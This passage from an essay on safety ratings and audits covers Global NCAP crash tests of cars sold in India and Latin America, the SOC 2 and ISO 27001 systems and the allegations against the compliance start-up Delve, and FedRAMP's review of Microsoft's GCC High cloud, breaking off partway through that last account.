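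| Peugeot Partner Patagónica | Argentina | Argentina | Two airbags, stability control | Poor for the driver's neck and chest, unstable structure, equivalent to zero stars |
| Hyundai Grand i10 | South Africa | India | Two airbags | Zero stars |

A crash between two cars favours the heavier one, so it isn't a reliable measure of either car's safety. But an Indian-built Grand i10 also got zero stars when Global NCAP tested it on its own for South Africa. According to Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa*, the side impact did more damage to the driver's chest than the rules allow, so the car lost all its points for adult protection.

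Hyundai built the safer saloon in Mexico for Americans but sold Mexicans a weaker one from India, so a lack of local skills was evidently not the obstacle. David Ward, the head of the charity behind Global NCAP, blamed the Mexican carmakers' association for lobbying to delay minimum standards that the United Nations recommends. Stephan Brodziak, Latin NCAP's chairman, blamed the lack of a safety label on new cars, because he thought a label would make carmakers compete beyond the legal minimum. India had by then tried both legal standards and safety ratings.

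Nissan is another example. In 2014, three of its American models could earn IIHS's highest award, and a fourth earned the ordinary Top Safety Pick. That year Nissan was also selling a new small car in India, the Datsun Go, whose body was so weak that Ward thought airbags would be pointless. IIHS's *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short* (2014) quoted Adrian Lund of IIHS: "Nissan engineers know how to build safe cars". The American awards were accurate, but they described cars that Indians couldn't buy. Brand names, Akerlof's remedy, don't help much here, because the Americans who rewarded Nissan for its safe cars had no reason to care about the Datsun.

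### India's first crash tests

Global NCAP published its first Indian results in January 2014. It tested the entry-level versions of five small cars that together made up about a fifth of India's new-car sales. None had airbags as standard, and all five got zero stars in a frontal crash at 64 km/h. In three of them, the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, the Tata Nano and the Hyundai i10, the structure collapsed so badly that airbags would have done little good. Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe* reports that four of the five also failed the UN's basic test at 56 km/h.

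Selling such cars was legal. In February 2014, the minister for heavy industries confirmed to the lower house of India's parliament that the country had no mandatory crash standard for whole vehicles (Lok Sabha, *Safety Standards for Small Cars*, 2014). The government was still building the laboratories that such a standard would require.

Global NCAP's *SaferCarsForIndia Timeline* records that a Nissan vice-president called the tests "absurd" and that the Indian carmakers' association accused Global NCAP of scaremongering. Carmakers also objected that the 64 km/h test speed was higher than in Europe's legal tests. When the Datsun Go and the Maruti Suzuki Swift got zero stars in November 2014, the transport ministry's top official called the results "a wake-up call to industry" and promised an Indian rating programme. The programme took nine more years, but crash standards applied to new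 models from October 2017 and to existing models two years later.

Buyers seemed not to care at first. Modi (2016), in *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test*, checked sales of the five cars from the first round of tests. Sales of the Alto were flat, while those of the Nano and Ford Figo had grown. Sales of the i10 had fallen because buyers were moving to the newer Grand i10, and Modi attributed the Volkswagen Polo's decline to the company's emissions scandal. An analyst at the research firm JATO Dynamics saw "no impact in the mass market". Jeep's dealers had noticed just as little effect after the Patriot's poor rating in the United States.

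Some carmakers changed their cars anyway. Volkswagen withdrew the version of the Polo without airbags when the first results came out, and a Polo with two airbags then got four stars. Nissan agreed to use better steel in the Datsun Go and to fit front airbags. Renault strengthened its Kwid after a zero-star result and offered a driver's airbag as an option. *Democratising safety* (Ward, 2018) reported that the version with the airbag became India's best-selling Kwid and took this as proof that safety sells. But buyers may have wanted that version for its other features.

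The publicity may explain these changes better than lost sales, which can't explain them if Modi's figures are right. A popular television programme featured the tests in 2014, and in August 2015 a court temporarily banned the sale in the state of Assam of cars that had failed crash tests.

### How the Tata Nexon got its fifth star

The Indian company Tata Motors made the Nano, one of the cars that had collapsed. In September 2017 it launched the Nexon, a small SUV. Every version had two airbags, seat belts that tighten in a crash, anti-lock brakes and anchorages for child seats. In August 2018 the Nexon got four stars for adult protection, which Global NCAP's *#SaferCarsForIndia Latest Results* (2018) described as comfortably above the new legal standard. Ward announced that the race was on for India's first five-star car.

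Tata won the fifth star four months later. Global NCAP (2018) explained that Tata had improved several features, including seat-belt reminders for the driver and front passenger, which became standard on every version. The Nexon also had to pass a side-impact test. Its score rose from 13.56 to 16.06 out of 17, according to Autocar India's *Tata Nexon secures five-star rating in Global NCAP crash tests* (2018). Carmakers rarely redesign a body in four months, so most of the protection was probably there from the start, and the prospect of a fifth star got Tata to make the remaining improvements. The child protection rating stayed at three stars.

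Global NCAP made its ratings harder to earn in July 2022. In 2023, Tata submitted an updated Nexon with six airbags and stability control as standard. The car got five stars again, with the second-highest score of the Indian campaign. In Global NCAP's *Tata does it again*, Ward called crash safety a core component of the Tata brand in India.

### Did safety sell Tatas?

Tata's managers think safety helped sell its cars. Barooah (2020), in *Safety emerges as the lead driver in Tata Motors’ PV sales upswing*, quoted Vivek Srivatsa, then Tata's head of car marketing, who said a huge number of customers now gave safety as their main reason for buying, up from second or third a year earlier. Tata's market share had risen from 4.6% to 7.7% in a year, and Srivatsa called the link with safety "quite a direct correlation". Petkar (2021), who was Tata's technology chief, listed safety ratings in *Crash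 Test* among the reasons Tata's revenue from cars had risen by 106% in a year.

Srivatsa had questioned people who had already chosen a Tata, during a pandemic in which Tata was advertising safety. MotorOctane's *Does Global NCAP rating matter to car buyers?* reports that Skoda commissioned a broader survey of 1,000 people, who ranked the crash rating first, the number of airbags second and fuel economy third. This survey still measured stated preferences rather than purchases, and Skoda stood to benefit from the result because it was selling a five-star car.

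Actual sales are more impressive. Dalvi (2022), in *India’s top five Global NCAP five-star-rated cars sell over 900,000 units*, counted sales up to September 2022 of the Nexon, two other Tata models and two from Tata's Indian rival Mahindra. Tata had sold 399,898 Nexons, half of them in the previous 15 months, and the Nexon had become India's best-selling SUV. But the totals count from each car's launch, so they include more than a year of Nexon sales from before it earned its fifth star.

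The timing also weakens the case for a direct link between ratings and sales. The Nexon got its fifth star in December 2018, but Tata's share of the market was still only 4.8% in the financial year that ended in March 2020. It climbed to 13.9% within the next three years. Over those years Tata also increased its showrooms from 806 to 1,410, raised its monthly capacity from about 20,000 cars to 50,000, launched electric models and benefited from a boom in SUVs, which made up two thirds of its sales according to *Tata Motors aims to capture PV, EV, CV demand in FY2024* (Dalvi, 2023). Tata told investors that its growth came from its range of models, electric network, showrooms, production and product quality. The ratings probably helped, but nobody has separated their effect from these other factors, the way Liu and colleagues did for American badges.

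### How rivals responded

Mahindra followed quickly. Its Marazzo got four stars on the same day the Nexon got five, and its XUV300 got five stars in early 2020. Maruti Suzuki, India's biggest carmaker, resisted for longer. After several of its models got one star in December 2022, its chairman, R. C. Bhargava, dismissed Global NCAP as largely funded by makers of parts such as airbags. Global NCAP replied that parts makers had never funded its crash tests. The suspicion wasn't absurd, since Modi had listed the airbag maker Autoliv among Global NCAP's partners at a time when India imported all its airbags.

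Then Maruti changed course. In late 2024 it launched a new version of its Dzire saloon with six airbags and stability control as standard, and volunteered it for testing. Global NCAP announced that it was Maruti's first five-star car. The Victoris SUV became the second. Ratings for the rest of the range vary. Global NCAP's *Mixed results for Maruti Suzuki* (2025) gave the Celerio three stars and the Ciaz one.

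### Ratings or laws

India was tightening its laws throughout, requiring a driver's airbag in every new car from July 2019 and two front airbags from the end of 2021. Comparing what carmakers changed with what the law required at the time helps separate the effect of ratings. The clearest example of that effect outside India is the Brazilian-built Ford Ka, which got zero stars from Latin NCAP in 2017 for poor side-impact protection. Ford reinforced the pillar between the doors, added energy-absorbing material to the doors and paid for a new test.

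| Change | What the law required then |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen drops the Polo without airbags, January 2014 | No crash test of a whole car |
| Toyota promises airbags in every car it sells in India, November 2014 | No airbags, though the government had just announced that rules were coming |
| Nissan strengthens the Datsun Go, March 2015 | Still no crash standard |
| Ford reinforces the Ka, June 2018 | Side-impact rules at most for new models, and the Ka was an existing one |
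| Tata gets a fifth star for the Nexon, December 2018 | A crash standard that the Nexon had already beaten |
| Maruti puts six airbags in every Dzire, late 2024 | Two airbags |

Ratings, and the publicity around them, must have caused at least some of these changes. The evidence is weakest for Toyota, which could anticipate a law, and for the Dzire. Maruti may have designed the Dzire to meet a six-airbag rule that the Indian government drafted in 2022, postponed, and withdrew in September 2023.

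Ratings improved particular models, sometimes years before the law required it, but not always by much. Latin NCAP (2018) noted that the Ka only just reached three stars and still gave weak protection to the driver's chest. The laws covered every car, including those whose makers would never have volunteered for a test. Ward, who had good reason to credit the ratings, attributed the improvement in Indian cars to both regulation and ratings.

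It is much harder to tell whether harm fell. India recorded 146,377 road deaths in 2017, and a different official count gives 155,622 for 2021. Both figures include pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom a stronger car body doesn't protect, and neither adjusts for the increase in vehicles on the road.

### Who chooses the car

India's own programme, Bharat NCAP, started in October 2023 and is voluntary for carmakers. A test costs about 6 million rupees, compared with 25 million abroad, according to The Pioneer's *Cars will face tougher safety checks from 2027* (2026). *Implementation of Bharat NCAP for Vehicle Safety* (2025), a minister's answer to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, reports that of the 14 models with results up to March 2025, 13 had five stars and one had four.

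Such results don't mean that nearly all Indian cars are safe. Carmakers decide which models to submit to Bharat NCAP, and they have little reason to pay for a bad rating. By July 2026 it had tested 31 models. Euro NCAP doesn't leave that choice to carmakers, and Global NCAP itself picked the popular Indian cars it tested in 2014. A buyer can't tell whether an unrated car is dangerous or its maker just hasn't bothered to have it tested. Unravelling, in which a missing rating comes to look like an admission of poor safety, requires buyers to assume that unrated cars are unsafe.

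Carmakers have also submitted expensive versions for testing. When Bharat NCAP launched, siliconindia's *India introduces its own vehicle crash safety program* reported that the plan was to test the base version of each model. For the Maruti Victoris, however, Bharat NCAP tested the top versions. In July 2026 it tested a ZXI+ automatic version of the Maruti Brezza, and Sur (2026), in *2026 Maruti Brezza scores 5-star Bharat NCAP rating*, noted that the result applies to every version. This may be harmless, since every Victoris has six airbags and stability control, and the top versions add mainly driver-assistance electronics. But the choice of version mattered for Renault's Duster. In 2017 its basic Indian version got zero stars, and Renault asked Global NCAP to test one with a driver's airbag, which got three. The same model had four stars in Latin America, and the difference turned out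 to be a smaller airbag in the Indian car.

From October 2027, a tougher version of Bharat NCAP will also assess how well cars avoid crashes and protect pedestrians, and how quickly help can arrive.

### The argument about affordability

When Global NCAP began testing in India, the industry told it that Indians were too sensitive to price to care about safety. Bhargava went further in November 2014 and argued that adding safety features would make the roads less safe. This makes sense if a higher price keeps a family on a motorcycle, which is much more dangerous in a crash than even a weak car. A safety rule could then lead to more deaths among people priced out of cars than it prevents among car buyers.

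The objection is weaker against basic protection than against six airbags. The most basic Tata Punch, which had two airbags and started at 549,000 rupees, got five stars in 2021 under the older rules. Toyota's Indian sales rose by 19% in the eight months after it made airbags standard. These facts don't settle the matter, because car sales don't include families who stayed on motorcycles. But price sensitivity is a weak justification for the Duster's smaller airbag, since the Duster was not among India's cheapest cars and the smaller airbag can't have saved Renault much.

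### Why Tata responded and Hyundai mostly didn't

Tata's reasons for making safety part of its brand, and Hyundai's for not doing so, have to be inferred from what the two companies did. Tata's crash-test results were national news in its home market, and only one company could be the first to make a five-star car in India. Tata also had little to lose, since its market share was small, the Nano had embarrassed it, and it had run its own crash laboratory since 1997. Maruti sold the most cars, so it had the most to lose from a new way of comparing them, and it resisted for a decade.

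In Mexico, by contrast, a buyer comparing two Hyundais in a showroom saw no safety label, and the one Hyundai sold in the United States wasn't there. A zero-star result in South Africa also wouldn't have hurt Hyundai in the United States, where its cars had to meet American rules and face IIHS's tests.

Differences between buyers can't be the whole explanation, because Tata and Hyundai both sell to Indians. By April 2026, Tata had ten models with five stars from Bharat NCAP, while Hyundai had only the Venue, which earned its stars that March (Business Today, 2026). The same buyers had influenced Tata much more, or at least had made it much more willing to submit its cars for testing. Without sales figures from Mexico and South Africa before and after the tests, it's impossible to tell whether buyers there ignored the results or never heard of them.

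## SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the Delve reports

Companies that buy cloud software have more power over their suppliers than a family has over a carmaker, because they can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier shows evidence of good security. In the United States that evidence is usually a SOC 2 report, and in much of the rest of the world it is an ISO 27001 certificate. Both mainly concern the protection of customers' data, and competition should do more to prevent harm to customers than harm to strangers.

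### How a supplier gets a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of American accountants, introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. Only a firm of certified public accountants can sign one. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees sells payroll software that runs on Amazon's servers and wants a SOC report.

A supplier seeking a SOC 2 report first decides which of its systems the report will cover. It then picks from five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly). Only security is compulsory, so two suppliers' SOC 2 reports may cover quite different things.

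The AICPA publishes criteria for each category. These are general goals, such as limiting who can access customers' data. The start-up writes its own controls to meet them, which are specific routines such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day.

The start-up then hires and pays an accounting firm. In a Type I examination, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type II examination, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. To test the routine for departing employees, the auditor might pick a sample of those who left and check when the start-up closed each account. If one stayed open for a month, the auditor records an exception.

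The finished report contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement from the start-up's managers, a description of the system, and a list of controls with the auditor's test and result for each. There is no pass mark. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the word "compliance", though companies that sell help with them use it constantly.

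SOC 2 reports are also confidential. The AICPA restricts them to readers who know enough about the supplier and its system to understand them, mostly customers' security staff. Carmakers often pay for Euro NCAP's tests but don't write them, whereas a SOC 2 supplier pays for its audit, chooses the scope, writes the controls and picks the auditor. Outsiders can't compare its report with anyone else's.

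### How ISO 27001 differs

ISO 27001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out how a company should assign responsibility for information security, find risks, and decide what to do about them. Here too, the supplier chooses the scope. It lists its risks, goes through the 93 reference controls in the standard's annex, and records which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

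The supplier pays a certification body, whose auditor reads these documents and later returns to check that staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, supervise certification bodies, but a supplier can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certification body.

Anyone can look at an ISO 27001 certificate, which is usually a page or two giving the scope and dates. It doesn't include the test results that make a SOC 2 report useful.

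### Why customers insist on them

A bank with hundreds of software suppliers can't inspect them all, so it asks each one for the results of someone else's inspection. Many contracts require such a report, and suppliers benefit because they can use one audit for many customers. The US government has its own scheme for cloud services, called FedRAMP. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the compliance company Scytale sent a truck with an LED screen around New York's Tech Week to tell start-ups that prospective customers would ask for a SOC 2 report that the start-ups didn't have.

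Buyers reveal a strong preference for these reports, since suppliers without one lose sales. It is less clear how closely buyers read them. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post by someone whose employer had bought its SOC 2 report through the start-up Delve, says that quite a few large customers ticked a box without opening the report. Others sent long questionnaires and asked for the evidence behind the report, and the employer lost several deals because it couldn't produce any. This is one unhappy company's experience, but it fits the way buyers treated crash ratings, where the badge affected car sales but the detailed grades behind it apparently didn't.

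### Are certified companies safer?

One firm that sells audits claims that certified companies have about 50% fewer breaches. Even if the figure is accurate, the audits may not be the cause, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

Suppose half of all suppliers are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. Three quarters of the careful suppliers get a certificate but only a quarter of the careless ones do, and getting certified doesn't change a supplier's security. The average risk is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%, among certified suppliers and 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%, or 8%, among uncertified ones. Certified suppliers therefore have 50% fewer breaches only because careful suppliers are more likely to get certified.

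Such a certificate would still help buyers find careful suppliers, just as schooling in Spence's model helps employers find productive workers without making anyone more productive. It would make the industry safer only if enough business moved to those suppliers.

Academic research on ISO 27001 has looked mostly at profits, and the results conflict. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no significant gain. *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca and colleagues, 2022) found that listed American companies became more profitable and productive after certification. Neither study counted breaches, so neither is evidence for or against the audit firm's claim.

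A study of American hospitals comes closer, although it concerns spending on security, not certificates. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) covers more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches, and it worked worst in hospitals classed as adopting security for show. The researchers guessed at this motive from traits such as size, age and ownership, but the result is still a reason to doubt that security bought to satisfy outsiders works as well as security bought for its own sake.

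When a badge is easy to get, it can attract the less trustworthy companies. TRUSTe sold websites a seal vouching for their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) checked sites with the seal against automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5% of them were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of sites without the seal. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. The Better Business Bureau vetted applicants for its own privacy seal more thoroughly, and sites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of its promised yearly checks, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

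The numerical example can also reproduce Edelman's result. If a quarter of the careful suppliers and three quarters of the careless ones held the certificate, certified suppliers would have twice as many breaches as the rest. So whether a SOC 2 report is a good or bad sign depends on how hard it is for a careless company to get one.

### The Delve allegations

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, who had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Delve in 2023. It sold software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits and promised results in days instead of months. The start-up investor Y Combinator backed Delve, which raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million.

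In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports public. DeepDelver published an analysis of the leaked files on March 18, 2026, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*.

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files. All but one contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices, and 492 contained the same grammatical mistake. The report without the shared sentence came from a company that had written its own system description, but its controls and the auditor's conclusions still matched those in the other reports.

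Of these, 259 were Type II reports, for which the auditor is supposed to test each control over several months. All 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test the control for security incidents because there had been none, and all were missing the same word from that sentence. All 259 also stated that no customer had left and that staff roles had not changed significantly.

If each of the 259 companies had a 1% chance of recording a security incident during its audit period, the chance that none did would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. With a 5% chance each, it would be about one in 590,000. DeepDelver accepted that the companies might really have had no breaches, but it is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer.

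Auditors and software vendors commonly use templates, and many of Delve's customers were similar young companies, so identical wording doesn't prove fraud. The more damaging allegation is that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion while they still had blanks where the customer was supposed to describe its system. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that customers had released and found that the auditor had added only a signature.

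The post also alleges that Delve supplied customers with ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a standard list of ten risks to adopt as their own risk assessment. A customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work. The author's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, that customers can choose their auditor, and that what the post calls fake evidence is a set of standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Kaushik and Kocalar blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in an April 3 video.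 Corporate Compliance Insights, which criticizes the SOC 2 market in general, stresses that the claims remain unproven.

| Claim | What supports it | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could open customers' reports | Copies of the reports that DeepDelver links to. Kaushik's email confirmed only that a document with links to draft reports was public | Human error, limited to that one document |
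| 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports share a stock sentence | DeepDelver's count, from files that the post links to | Similar reports come from standard industry templates |
| Someone wrote the auditors' conclusions before any audit | Drafts with blank descriptions and finished opinions | Independent auditors reach their own opinions |
| Delve supplied fake evidence | DeepDelver's screenshots and account of using the product | Templates are starting points for customers |
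| Customers' security was worse than their reports implied | DeepDelver's account of one employer | Customers are compliant and their reports are valid |

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Each Delve customer had its own report, and each of their buyers had perhaps one or two. Until the leak, nobody outside Delve and its auditors could compare hundreds of reports. Confidentiality protects details that would help an attacker, but here it also hid the pattern across the reports.

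Some accountants already suspected this was happening. The Journal of Accountancy published a warning in February 2026, before the DeepDelver post, that didn't name Delve. In it, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports from high-volume providers that were identical except for the client's logo. Companies that sell audit-preparation software refer clients to accounting firms, and a firm that depends on those referrals has good reason to be lenient. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said that mid-sized audit firms faced "intense fee pressures".

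DeepDelver's account of Delve's prices shows how low fees can go. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually agreed to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. According to the post, an automated scan replaced the penetration test. One of the auditors offered both audits for less than $2,000 when DeepDelver approached it directly.

In the earlier numerical example, honest certification survives only if cheating costs more than certifying honestly plus what a cheat saves by being careless. If DeepDelver is right, cheating cost less than certifying honestly even before counting those savings.

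### What happened to Delve

Investors and customers reacted within weeks. Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as parting ways. The AI companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were moving to Delve's competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models and had just suffered a malware attack, said it would be recertified through Delve's rival Vanta and find its own independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*.

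Akerlof expected customers to punish a brand by leaving, as some of Delve's did, and the threat of this may keep other vendors honest. But it took a leak, and an anonymous customer with time to read 494 reports, to make them leave. Those who left also bought new reports, so they hadn't given up on SOC 2.

Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free new audits. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's digest of TechCrunch's reporting. He didn't admit fraud, but his statement is hard to reconcile with the CEO's earlier email, which said every report was valid.

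The AICPA said it would act against members if it found they had broken professional standards, worked without a licence or avoided peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA also told reviewers to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, when a firm's timelines look unreasonably short. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work doesn't conform to professional standards. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of reviews of SOC 2 firms early in the process from June 1, 2026.

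This addresses what the leak revealed, since reviewers can now do on a small scale what DeepDelver did with the whole set. But it depends on a review taking place. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new accounting firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. People who run a bad firm could sign reports for a year and a half and then start another. Pearlman works for a company that sells checks on suppliers, but the 18-month rule comes from the AICPA.

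The courts have not resolved any of this yet. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says a class action followed, but no stronger source confirms it. Several law firms are pursuing Mercor, an AI recruiting company, over a data breach that exposed about 40,000 people. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* ties that breach to Mercor's use of Delve, but Captain Compliance promotes one of Delve's competitors, and nobody has shown that a genuine audit would have prevented the breach.

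### The case for a minimum standard

Even a flawed certificate can improve security at companies that would otherwise do nothing. A start-up with ten employees may have no record of who can open its customer database and no plan for a breach, and its founders would rather build features. A large customer that insists on a SOC 2 report gives them a commercial reason to write the plan.

DeepDelver's complaints partly support this view. Delve's process took each employee about two hours, including a background check, security training, and half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots to prove it. Delve accepted some laptops without disk encryption, but other employees presumably secured theirs earlier than they would have otherwise. Customers who asked questions beyond the report had a larger effect, because they led the employer to bring in an outside security adviser and start doing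 the work properly.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such and colleagues, 2019) assessed the five controls behind Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government. It concluded that these controls, which include firewalls and prompt software updates, would stop or limit nearly all the common internet attacks it considered on small companies' networks. The paper assessed the controls themselves, so it doesn't show that every certificate holder has them in place.

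Software vendors argue that cheaper preparation brings SOC 2 within reach of more companies. This is a fair argument for tools that connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically. They lower the cost of an honest report and may make cheating harder, since a screenshot is easier to fake than a live connection. But cutting costs becomes a problem when it reduces the auditor's testing.

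But a minimum standard gives companies no reason to exceed it. Once every competitor has a clean report, having one wins no extra business, much as five-star safety ratings stopped distinguishing new cars.

### What a clean report means for an AI company

Delve's customers included several AI companies, and established AI developers also use SOC 2 reports to reassure corporate buyers. A genuine, clean Type II report means an auditor found that the company's controls, within the scope it chose, worked during the audit period. A bank about to send customer records to an AI company has good reason to care whether the company's former employees can still log in.

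A SOC 2 report contains little information about the AI model. The current criteria date from 2017. IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* records that the AICPA published the draft in September 2016, more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An AI company could restrict access, encrypt its backups and log every code change while selling a model that invents medical advice or helps someone plan a cyberattack. The auditor need not report either problem as an exception, because the company may not have written a control that covers it.

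Auditors can apply the old criteria to AI to some extent. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* argues for fitting AI risks into the existing framework, which already requires a company to identify and analyse its risks. An AI company could therefore list manipulated prompts as a risk, write controls against them and have its auditor test those controls, but it can also get a clean report without doing any of this.

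The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that they would add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned training data and automated decisions. In November the AICPA also proposed changing how suppliers describe their systems in the reports (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The new criteria would apply to audits that start on or after December 31, 2027, although suppliers could adopt them earlier. Until then, most buyers who ask an AI company for a SOC 2 report will get one based on criteria from 2017.

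Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing rules, a supplier doesn't have to address every point of focus, and it decides with its auditor whether its controls meet the broader criteria. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a supplier with weak controls on AI could still get a clean report, provided its auditor accepted its controls as adequate overall.

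Companies can already get a separate certificate for AI under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA is also piloting a certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Even under the proposed criteria, a SOC 2 auditor would check that a company monitors its model but wouldn't test how the model behaves.

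## Microsoft's government cloud and FedRAMP

The US government looks like the sort of customer that could start a race to the top. It spends billions of dollars on cloud services and employs security experts. Since 2011 it has also had its own approval scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), so it doesn't have to rely on an audit report whose scope the supplier chose. In December 2024, FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product for highly sensitive data, although its reviewers had concluded that they couldn't judge how secure the product was.

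The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the reviewers' doubts in March 2026. It drew on internal memos, emails and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous. Microsoft disputes much of the account.

### One review for every agency

Agencies used to vet cloud services separately, and they sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. The White House budget office set up FedRAMP so that one review could serve every agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) now runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) describes three levels of risk, based on how much damage a loss of data would do. The top level usually covers systems for law enforcement, emergency services, finance and health, where the damage could be catastrophic.

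As with SOC 2, the supplier hires and pays its own assessor. But the supplier must choose an assessor that FedRAMP has approved, the government sets the requirements, and FedRAMP's staff can question the assessor's work.

FedRAMP's small office couldn't keep up with demand. By late 2024, approval was taking over a year and sometimes nearly two, and FedRAMP had approved only a little over 350 services in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). Many agencies therefore took what FedRAMP calls the agency path. An agency reviews a product itself against FedRAMP's standards, authorises it for its own use and starts using it. The product then goes to FedRAMP for a final review. Until that review is finished, the public FedRAMP Marketplace lists the product as "in process", and other agencies can adopt it too.

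### The missing diagrams

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department allowed only US citizens to maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver, and its IT specialists thought GCC High could meet the department's needs. Melinda Rogers, then the deputy chief information officer, approved the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. GCC High reached FedRAMP's office that April.

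FedRAMP requires suppliers to encrypt data as it moves between servers, so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves through each service and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said this was too challenging. The reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption happens. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had the detail it wanted. One former reviewer told ProPublica that they "never got past Exchange."

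Microsoft's own engineers had also struggled to map its products, according to two people who worked on its government cloud. The products are built partly on decades-old code, and one reviewer compared them to a "pile of spaghetti pies".

FedRAMP knew that assessors might not want to criticise the companies that paid them, so it encouraged them to share concerns in confidence. A former reviewer said that Microsoft's two assessors, Coalfire and then Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos still recommended GCC High in its official assessment. If the reviewer is right, the assessors gave FedRAMP a franker opinion in private than the one agencies could read. Coalfire didn't answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet and says Microsoft submitted all the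 required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to the loss of accreditation.

In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. After a call with the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed he had its support to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else. In October 2023 he ended the review of GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft over three years, and they still couldn't see where the security gaps were. Microsoft could apply again, but it would have to start over.

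### From rejection to approval

That December, Microsoft and the Justice Department met with FedRAMP at GSA headquarters. John Bergin, a former Army official who was Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him. A Justice official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight".

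Bergin's argument has some logic. FedRAMP approves the assessors, so if it doubts their work, it should raise those doubts with them. But FedRAMP had done so with Kratos, and a second review is most useful when the supplier pays the firm that does the first.

The Justice Department had its own reasons to want approval. Rogers had won praise for the new system and would have been the official responsible if hackers got into it before FedRAMP had approved it. Leaving the system would have been expensive and difficult, and the department thought the cloud was better than its old data centres. By 2024, other agencies and defence contractors such as Boeing were also using GCC High. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards. Some contractors therefore worried about losing their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

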